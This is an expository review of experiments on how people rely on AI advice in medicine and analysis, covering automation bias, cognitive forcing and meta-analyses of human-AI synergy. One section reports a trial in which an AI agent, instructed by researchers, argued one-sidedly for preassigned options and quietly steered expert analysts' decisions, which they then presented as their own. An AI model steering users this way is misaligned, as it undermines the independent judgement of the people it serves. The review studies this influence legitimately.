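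People who could see the formula were also worse at catching a large error. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a small flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't see the formula, and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. This resembles the missing appendix, because the simple formula left out the number of bedrooms, and being able to see both the omission and the bedroom count didn't help participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures distracted people from the flat itself. When they added a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual, seeing the formula no longer did any harm.

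A missing appendix is a clearer signal than an extra bathroom, and doctors know more about appendicitis than most online workers know about Manhattan property. The experiment also supports part of Rudin's case. The researchers knew which flats would mislead the model because they could read its formula, and a hospital's technical staff could look for such faults in the same way before doctors use a model. According to Fok, an explanation that matches the model's reasoning may help developers find faults, but for a single decision it matters less than whether the person can check the answer. A long list of accurate numerical weights, for example, matches the model's reasoning but is nearly impossible to use. The case for readable models is therefore stronger for finding faults before use than for helping doctors with individual decisions.

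### Thinking before seeing the answer

A designer can also change when people see the explanation without changing its content. Cognitive forcing, a method already used in medicine to reduce diagnostic errors, interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it with a model's advice. Some participants had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

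The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. The simulated model identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, participants chose the right ingredient 8% of the time when the recommendation and explanation appeared at once, 27% under cognitive forcing, and 49% when they had no model. Cognitive forcing therefore reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong recommendations.

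Across all questions, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. If a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, these figures imply that people with forcing did about five percentage points worse when the model was right. Both groups did better than people without a model (42%) and worse than the model alone. Forcing is most attractive where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than ignoring a right one. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one a hospital should choose.

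Buçinca and colleagues report that people disliked the designs that protected them best, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the systems with forcing as more complex. Average trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant. The stronger evidence is that the more people trusted and liked the system they used, the worse they did when it was wrong. This correlation might reflect the design, or trusting people might just follow bad advice.

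The benefit may also depend on the user. When the researchers scored both the ingredient removed and its replacement, cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work (from 2% to 11% correct when the model was wrong) but did not clearly help the others (from 3% to 6%). When they scored only the ingredient removed, both groups improved by similar amounts. All of these people were paid volunteers, though researchers have since tried cognitive forcing on physicians.

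The experiments with flats offer some further support for committing to a view first. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned there would be a model, and seeing its formula then did not make them worse at correcting its errors. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or later, so other differences between the experiments could explain this. Committing to a view first also gives the hospital the records it needs to learn a deferral rule.

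### Counting mistakes of reliance

Results like these also depend on how researchers define relying too much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing definitions. Ten studies count a person as relying too much whenever they end up agreeing with a wrong recommendation. Another ten look at whether people keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong and give up a wrong one when the advice is right. The remaining two assess whether the model's influence made the decision better or worse.

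The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions wrongly, and a person had already given the same wrong answer to 60 of them. She then changes 10 of her 40 right answers to match the model. Under the first definition, she relied on the model wrongly in 70% of cases, but under the second, she gave in to it in only 25% of the 40 cases that count, because the 60 shared mistakes are left out.

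Fok would judge reliance by whether a person followed whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgement or the model's, given what she could know at the time, rather than by the outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999%, following the model is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, although the usual measure counts that decision as a mistake. Fok's standard is fairer to a doctor whose decision someone later reviews, but it requires good estimates of her accuracy and the model's on cases of that kind.

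Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance. They list highlighted features, similar past cases and displays of the model's uncertainty among those that had no effect. But 20 of the 22 studies had people answer before they saw any advice, because the newer measures require a first answer. Answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so these studies may underestimate how often people accept wrong advice when software shows its recommendation straight away. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay participants, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

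## Experiments with doctors, analysts and other professionals

Experiments with hospital doctors, radiologists, dentists and data analysts have found that expertise protects against bad recommendations less than most defenders of human oversight assume. One might expect an experienced doctor to catch bad recommendations that an online volunteer would accept, because she knows things the volunteer doesn't and has a patient and a licence to protect.

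### A model that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with a model's help. The researchers call all 48 physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants first read that the model had 96% accuracy in validation. But the researchers had set its recommendations by hand, so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and none in the last ten. In the last ten they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

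Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the model while it performed well. Once it deteriorated, they were more accurate than the model but less accurate than people working unaided in the same experiment. The question had only two answers, so anyone who realised that the model was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100% there by contradicting it. Afterwards, 12.5% of participants mentioned a decline in reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

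Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation. This kind of cognitive forcing had made volunteers less likely to accept wrong answers about the carbohydrates in meals, but it didn't help here. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52% and those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. The first group's unaided answers had not become measurably worse over the session, so they were changing correct answers after seeing the recommendation. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, which makes it hard to tell what caused the gap between the groups.

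Participants lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the model. This can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and believes that the model is right about 96%. If their errors are independent, she should expect the model to be right in 86% of their disagreements, so each one looks like her own mistake. She would also find it hard to judge the model's accuracy from how often they disagree. She would disagree with a 90% accurate model on about 26% of recordings and with a 60% accurate one on about 44%, a difference of roughly two in a block of ten.

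Supporters of transparency ask for information about a system as a whole, such as the 96% figure. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that this figure led participants to doubt themselves once it was no longer accurate. They suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting failures, because they can monitor many patients at once. A hospital that counted disagreements would easily notice a rise from 260 to 440 per 1,000 patients.

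### Explanations from a biased model

Explanations might still protect clinicians from a model's errors, because clinicians can judge the reasons given better than volunteers can. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a trial published in *JAMA* with 457 American hospital clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some also saw an explanation that marked the areas of the chest X-ray on which the model had based its prediction.

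Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The experiment also included biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped modestly, but they did not come close to cancelling the harm.

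### Novices and experts

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, provides the clearest comparison by experience level. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Before rating each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

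| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the software handles well would learn little about who could cope with its errors. The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the novices, but still got most of those mammograms wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a similar result from a 2004 study, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

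Automated tools can also harm experts' judgements more than novices'. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used an automated tool. Six readers are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes sense, because a tool that is better than a novice and worse than an expert will improve the novice's judgements and worsen the expert's.

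Evidence from dentistry is mixed. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students checked X-rays for bone loss between the roots of a tooth. Accuracy was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with visual marks on the image and 84.4% with written recommendations. These differences were not statistically significant, so despite the summary's title, the trial is not good evidence that the tool made dentists less accurate overall. However, students who saw the marks agreed more often with wrong recommendations on some difficult teeth. Faculty members who saw the marks reported less confidence afterwards than the students did.

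Early-career dentists did much better with a tool for finding tooth decay. In *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* (2026), they found 67.4% of decayed teeth alone and 82.4% with the tool, with no more false alarms. The tool alone found 79.2%, but it raised fewer false alarms than the dentists using it. The published rates imply that about 28 in every 1,000 teeth were decayed. Dentists with the tool would find 23 of these and wrongly flag about 25 healthy teeth, while the tool alone would find 22 and wrongly flag about 16. Adding the dentist catches one more decayed tooth but raises nine or ten more false alarms, which may or may not be worthwhile.

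### How radiologists weigh a probability

Most of these experiments gave professionals only a recommendation, so they did not show whether professionals would do better with a probability. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of probabilities in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without a model's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history, which the model did not use, improved their assessments. The probabilities made no clear difference on average, but they helped when the model's predictions were confident and did harm when they were uncertain.

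Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. Radiologists gave the model's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. To illustrate the second error with invented numbers, suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, giving even odds, or 50%. The radiologist and the model both see the shadow, and both arrive at 50%. The model's figure adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%. If she also gives it only half weight, she multiplies by two instead and reaches 67%, which is still too high.

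The doctor who found a rigid abdomen had the same problem, because she could not tell how much of her finding the model had already counted. Calibration doesn't solve it, since both parties' 50% estimates were accurate, and years of reading X-rays apparently don't either. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these errors, a hospital should usually assign each case to the radiologist or to the model, and seldom to a radiologist assisted by the model. But their results on clinical history show that the cases assigned to the model would lose the benefit of a radiologist reading the history.

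### Physicians with language models

A doctor can discuss a case with a language model, ask for alternatives and challenge its reasoning. The best-known trial, by Goh and colleagues (2024), used GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, found no other eligible study of this kind. It reports that 50 physicians worked through 244 written cases. Some physicians had GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

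*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model therefore achieved almost none of the possible improvement. The article attributes such results to physicians dismissing correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions. If that is right, the main problem in this trial was algorithm aversion, whereas in the heart-sounds experiment it was automation bias. A hospital that responded to the heart-sounds experiment by training its doctors to be more sceptical of machine recommendations could make things worse where doctors already dismiss correct ones.

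Newer trials have not shown which physicians benefit most. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then did so again on the same day with a language model's help. The benefit did not differ significantly by seniority (p = 0.10), but the trial was probably too small to detect such a difference, and it excluded junior physicians. Some of the benefit may also have come from seeing each case a second time rather than from the model.

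*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) comes closer to a real consultation. Physicians had to question a simulated patient aloud, and the simulator, which ran on GPT-4o, revealed only what they asked about. The trial measured diagnostic accuracy and how often physicians submitted a wrong diagnosis that matched a visible AI suggestion. The comparison group had no outside aids, so any advantage for the copilot group would partly reflect the other group's lack of reference sources, which Goh and colleagues allowed both groups to use. There is also little evidence on how explanations influence physicians in such trials. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that most earlier studies scored the diagnoses and neglected the explanations.

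### Analysts and the coin flip

Much professional work, unlike classifying a heart sound as normal or abnormal, involves choices with more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who give work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out cause and effect.

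The analysts had about an hour to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members, and to recommend whether to extend it or end it. They used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices they faced on the way:

- whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating costs,
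- whether to compare changes over time between farms with and without the service, or to compare their levels after statistical adjustment,
- whether to estimate the effect for the enrolled farms or for all members, and
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

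The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, where 50% would have meant no influence. When the agent argued against a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 77% of decisions, though, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

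The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. When the agent favoured one recommendation, analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it (p = 0.069), so the true effect could be zero. Herdagdelen and colleagues then looked for an indirect effect. The agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An indirect effect is plausible because the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each analytical choice could move the estimate by several points. But this analysis was exploratory and left out analysts who recommended a compromise.

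When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting alone does not explain these answers. The Transmitter describes an older experiment with a similar result. Estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had altered, and the prices influenced them as much as they influenced students. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

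Experience didn't reliably protect the analysts either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that education, self-rated skill and trust in AI made no reliable difference. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Almost a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis, and all were new to the subject matter. An agronomist might have held firmer views about how to measure a harvest. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

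Anthropic instructed the agent to take sides, which a company would not normally do. But an agent without such instructions made the same five choices in 91% of test runs, so it had strong leanings of its own. The trial didn't test whether it would have pressed them on the analysts as persistently.

Working with the agent also had benefits. IT之家 reports serious errors of method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. Only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report. The comparison is weak because participants were not randomly assigned, but the gap is large. An employer might well accept some loss of independence on open questions in exchange for far fewer clear mistakes.

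### Choices that no outcome can settle

Calibration doesn't help with choices like these. If the agent had stated 80% confidence that the cooperative should measure harvests per hectare, no later event could show whether 80% was accurate. The cooperative can find out how much wheat its members grew, but whether to care more about land or money depends on its aims. The choice between statistical methods is a little different because the service has a true effect. But nobody can observe that effect directly, since nobody sees what the same farms would have grown without the advice.

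The usual measures of reliance fail too, because none of the agent's options was wrong. An analyst who followed all of them could produce a report that any reviewer would pass. The harm is that the board may not get the independent judgement it believes it is paying for. KIberblick reports the researchers' warning that a signature is becoming weaker evidence of such judgement. If many organisations use the same model, they may also reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

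Medical decisions also involve choices like this, for example the risk above which to scan a patient for appendicitis. If a chatbot proposed 20% and gave a fluent reason, a doctor might adopt that threshold without noticing that she could also have defended 10%.

To be transparent about a choice of this kind, an agent would have to show the user that there is a choice, which neither a confidence value nor a list of reasons for one answer does. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option", and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. They propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Turner suggests putting a standing instruction to do this in the file that an agent reads before it starts work. The trial tested none of these remedies, and the heart-sounds experiment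 is a reason not to expect too much from asking for the user's view first.

An agent could also show how much the choices affect the result. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, which software can run in minutes. If 15 of them put the gain from the advisory service above the board's threshold, the board needn't worry much about which one the analyst picked. If only eight do, the board should know that the recommendation depends on a preference, so that it can state its own. Someone would still have to decide which options are reasonable, and a biased agent might influence that too.

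Turner points out that people's own accounts of how much they relied on AI don't capture its full influence, so asking professionals to declare their use of it would reveal only part of that influence. The 85% of analysts who left the agent out of their explanations may not have been trying to hide it. A record of the conversation would be more useful to someone who later has to establish who made the decision, because it would show who first proposed each option.

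### No patient at stake

Experiments with invented cases and staged failures let researchers study errors that would be unethical to cause in the care of real patients. Because the researchers know the right answers and control the advice, they can tell whether a wrong recommendation led a professional to change a correct judgement, which hospital records seldom show.

Recommendations in these experiments were wrong much more often than a good tool's would be in practice, so the total damage in an experiment is a poor guide to the damage in a clinic. Half of all recommendations in the heart-sounds experiment were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. If they responded in the same way whatever the error rate, their overall accuracy would be about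 62% with 30% of suggestions wrong and about 78% with 2% wrong.

People could also respond worse to each error, and probably would. Schlicker and colleagues note that long use of a highly accurate system may increase a doctor's trust in it and erode the doctor's own skill. A radiologist who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row may examine the next one less carefully than a study participant who saw an error every few minutes.

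Written cases also prevent doctors from doing much of their job. Participants in the heart-sounds experiment could not examine the patient, ask about symptoms, check vital signs or learn things a recording can't reveal, such as a missing appendix. But they had no other patients waiting and could replay each sound as often as they liked. Some mistakes that count as final in an experiment would not be final in a hospital, where an unsure doctor can order another test or ask a colleague, and a patient sent home with the wrong diagnosis may come back the next day.

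## What pooled experiments show

Individual experiments give conflicting results on whether a person and a model do better together, partly because the tasks, models and participants differ. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for features associated with larger or smaller effects.

One experiment may count correct diagnoses and another may measure errors in house price estimates, so the analyst has to put the results on a common scale. Hedges' g does this by dividing the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, with a slight correction for small samples. If doctors get 70% of cases right alone and 75% with a model, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is 5/10 = 0.5. The average doctor with the model then does better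 than about 69% of doctors without it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A hospital can't convert a pooled g back into numbers of patients, because the same five-point gain would give a g of 1.0 among doctors whose scores varied half as much.

### Better than people, worse than the better party

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, a model alone and the two together. On average, people with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy on average. This second effect was −0.23 for both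 experts and non-experts.

Individual results varied widely around that average. Of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 were positive, so synergy was fairly common.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using almost entirely different studies. They collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers and found augmentation of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure rests on only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because the other researchers did not test the model alone. An organisation that reads one of those other studies can learn that the tool helps people, but not whether adding people improves on the tool alone.

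Results in medicine are similar but less certain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone, and it calls the evidence preliminary.

### What goes with a gain

Both meta-analyses also compare experiments with and without a given feature. The 2024 figures in the table are values of g for synergy.

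| Feature | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | −0.25 with, −0.21 without; no significant difference | More augmentation with explanations (p = 0.002) |
| Confidence display | −0.12 with, −0.29 without; no significant difference | Not discussed |
| Task type | −0.27 for decisions, +0.19 for creating content (p = 0.006) | The model's lead over people was larger in decision tasks |
| Who is better alone | −0.54 if the model, +0.46 if the person (p < 0.001) | More augmentation if the model is better (p = 0.007) |
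| Division of labour | +0.22 with (only 4 effects), −0.24 without; no significant difference | More augmentation (p = 0.005) and better synergy (p = 0.031) |

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the relative ability of people and models made the largest difference to how well they performed together. In two of the tasks they describe, people received advice from a model that was right 73% of the time. Advice raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90% at recognising birds, and from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews, which was still below the model's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

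Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. A person who ignores the model does as well as the better of the two if the model is weaker, but falls short by the full difference between them if it is stronger. If this is right, better models will make synergy harder to reach unless people also change how they use them.

Division of labour means that person and model handle different parts of the work. By 2024, only three experiments had tried it with a split fixed in advance. Physiotherapists who gave a model feedback on which features of a patient mattered reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the model. A deferral system for classifying images reached 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model. But people who edited a model's summaries produced worse ones (5.5 out of 7)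 than people who wrote their own (5.8). The 2026 result is more encouraging because it draws on more experiments.

The two analyses disagree about explanations. Generative models produce explanations in prose, which may help people more than the highlighted features common in older experiments, as it seemed to with the law-school logic questions. The 2026 finding is also about augmentation, which can come simply from following a better model more often, as in the early experiments on explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain in synergy.

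Feedback after each case, which doctors often lack, may also matter. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants received explanations, synergy was +0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48) with such feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it. Plausibly, people need to see which reasons accompany wrong answers before they can use reasons to spot errors. However, no experiment had randomly assigned feedback, and only 24 effects combined it with explanations.

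None of these exploratory comparisons shows cause, which is what matters most to a hospital choosing a design. Experiments that divided the labour may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) did not correct for multiple comparisons, and twenty comparisons with no real effect would produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. The link between division of labour and synergy (p = 0.031) could easily be such a result.

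The confidence result provides little evidence about calibration. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded whether participants saw a confidence value, but not whether the value was accurate. Because the result pools accurate and inaccurate values, it can't show what effect accurate ones would have.

### A review carried out by AI agents

In the 2026 analysis, AI agents did nearly all the reading. They followed citations from an initial set of papers to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after looking for the full texts. They then extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The agents repeat this process on a schedule, so the estimates will change as researchers publish new experiments.

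To check the work, an agent built on another company's model re-examined 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts; the full-text disagreements came from papers it couldn't open. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but that result is still compatible with errors in almost 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage themselves. They acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes, and that an eligible paper missed early on never reaches the later stages.

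The augmentation figure may also be too high because researchers left disappointing small studies unpublished. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, a pattern that such omissions can produce. Vaccaro and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024. They found no clear sign of it for synergy, and when they removed eight outlying experiments from the 2026 data, synergy was still negative, at −0.20 rather than −0.35.

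### Counting who was right

An average can show that a person and a model together did worse than the better of the two alone, but not where they went wrong. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed in October 2026 give more detail, because clinicians answered both before and after seeing the model's answer. Each case therefore has one of eight reliance patterns, depending on whether the clinician's first answer, the model's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong. In an override, for example, the clinician disagrees with the model and keeps her own answer, which may be right or wrong.

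| Person first | Model | Final | Knee MRI | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 38 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 45 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 16 |
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 161 |

In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with and without a simulated AI system. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the model, which was right 80% of the time by itself. The radiologists overrode the model 440 times, correctly in 202 cases and wrongly in 238. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their first answer in 91% of the cases where it was right and 84% of the cases where it was wrong, so they were only slightly more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one.

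Orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays were right 79% of the time alone and 88% of the time with a real AI system, which was right 78% of the time by itself. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their first answer in 90% of the cases where it was right and only 19% of those where it was wrong. The result comes from just 12 images, and the 288 decisions in the table don't match the paper's description of seven orthopaedists, who would have made 84 if each had read every image once. The study is an example of synergy, where the pair does better than either alone, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect that.

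The pair's lead over the model, in cases, is

correct overrides − wrong overrides + shared errors put right − shared right answers spoiled.

This sum is 202 − 238 + 1 − 11 = −46 for the knee scans and 45 − 9 + 10 − 16 = +30 for the X-rays. The most general condition for synergy that Campagner and colleagues prove is that both this sum and the matching sum for the pair's lead over the person are positive. Since all the other cases cancel out, this condition is the definition of synergy rearranged, so it can't be used to predict whether a new system will succeed.

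Separating agreements from disagreements helps a hospital find out what went wrong. In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists abandoned 16 correct answers that they and the model had agreed on, and corrected 10 errors they had shared with it. A rule that made agreed answers final would have added six correct answers and raised accuracy to 90%. In the knee study, the same rule would have added ten correct answers in 1,548 cases, leaving the radiologists and model together at 78%, still below the model alone, so those radiologists needed help with disagreements. The no-free-lunch theorem showed that no fixed rule can settle disagreements well for every set of patients, but a radiologist who disagrees with the model can look at the scan again.

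Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, but not in the four where the model had been more accurate than the clinicians. In each of those four, Campagner and colleagues counted far more cases of clinicians rejecting right advice than accepting wrong advice (238 to 21 for the knee scans). The clinicians were overriding the model too often, or in the wrong cases. This doesn't fit well with the explanation the paper suggests, a "dominance trap" in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it.

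This calculation also reduces what a hospital must record. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the doctor and model together are more accurate than the model alone if the final decisions that differ from the model's are right more often than wrong. The hospital can count these right and wrong decisions without knowing the doctor's first answer, provided it eventually learns the true diagnosis. Meehl wanted the same count for specialists who declare a case to be an exception. But to find out whether the model improves on the doctor, the hospital still needs answers that she gave without it.

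### Is synergy the right standard?

Sometimes the law or the profession requires a doctor to make the decision. The hospital then can't use the model alone, so a comparison with it may seem irrelevant. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that augmentation is a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. By that standard, the knee MRI system was a small success, because it raised the radiologists' accuracy by one percentage point.

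For the knee scans, the requirement still lowered accuracy, since the pair got about three fewer cases right per 100 than the model did alone. People might accept that in return for a decision-maker who can answer to the patient, but they should know they are making this trade. Radiologists could remove the shortfall by approving every recommendation, which would formally satisfy the requirement but leave nobody exercising judgement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a person "ceremonially 'in the loop'" in this way.

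In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, a reviewer of an earlier version raised a different objection, that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions to catch rare and serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. Suppose a model alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients, five of them fatal, while a doctor using the model makes 60, one of them fatal. The pair is less accurate, but most patients would prefer it. If a fatal error counts as 20 ordinary ones, the model's weighted total is 145 and the pair's is 79.

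The reviewer is right about the measure, and Vaccaro and colleagues now recommend weighting errors by how serious their consequences are. But weighting doesn't establish that doctors catch the fatal errors, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms are some reason to doubt that they do. The pooled experiments can't settle the question either, because participants typically judged about 30 cases, according to Berger and colleagues, which is too few to include many errors that occur once in 1,000 cases.

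Ferrario and colleagues argue that regulators should not make synergy a compliance target at all. If a model were always right, no pair could beat it, so a doctor who followed it every time would fail the test without making a single mistake. They would have regulators ask for monitoring, incident reports and fresh tests after updates. Where a pair does achieve synergy, they propose subtracting what it costs:

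net gain = gain over the better party − λ × cost,

where λ is the improvement that an institution demands per unit of cost. If a pair gets three more diagnoses right per 100 patients than the better party, and each patient takes five extra minutes, every additional correct diagnosis costs 167 minutes of a doctor's time. A hospital might gladly pay that for cancer and refuse it for a sprained ankle.

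Their own example is a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a speaker-recognition tool compare robbery calls with recordings of suspects. The two usually produce the same result, so having the examiner work through each case with the tool adds little accuracy. It also takes time she needs for other cases, and she has to document every extra step well enough to defend it in court.

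## Trials and monitoring of systems in medical use

A trial inside a screening programme can measure errors too rare for a short experiment. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers running the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women who came for breast screening to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the trial's final results.

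### The Swedish mammography trial

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

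| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
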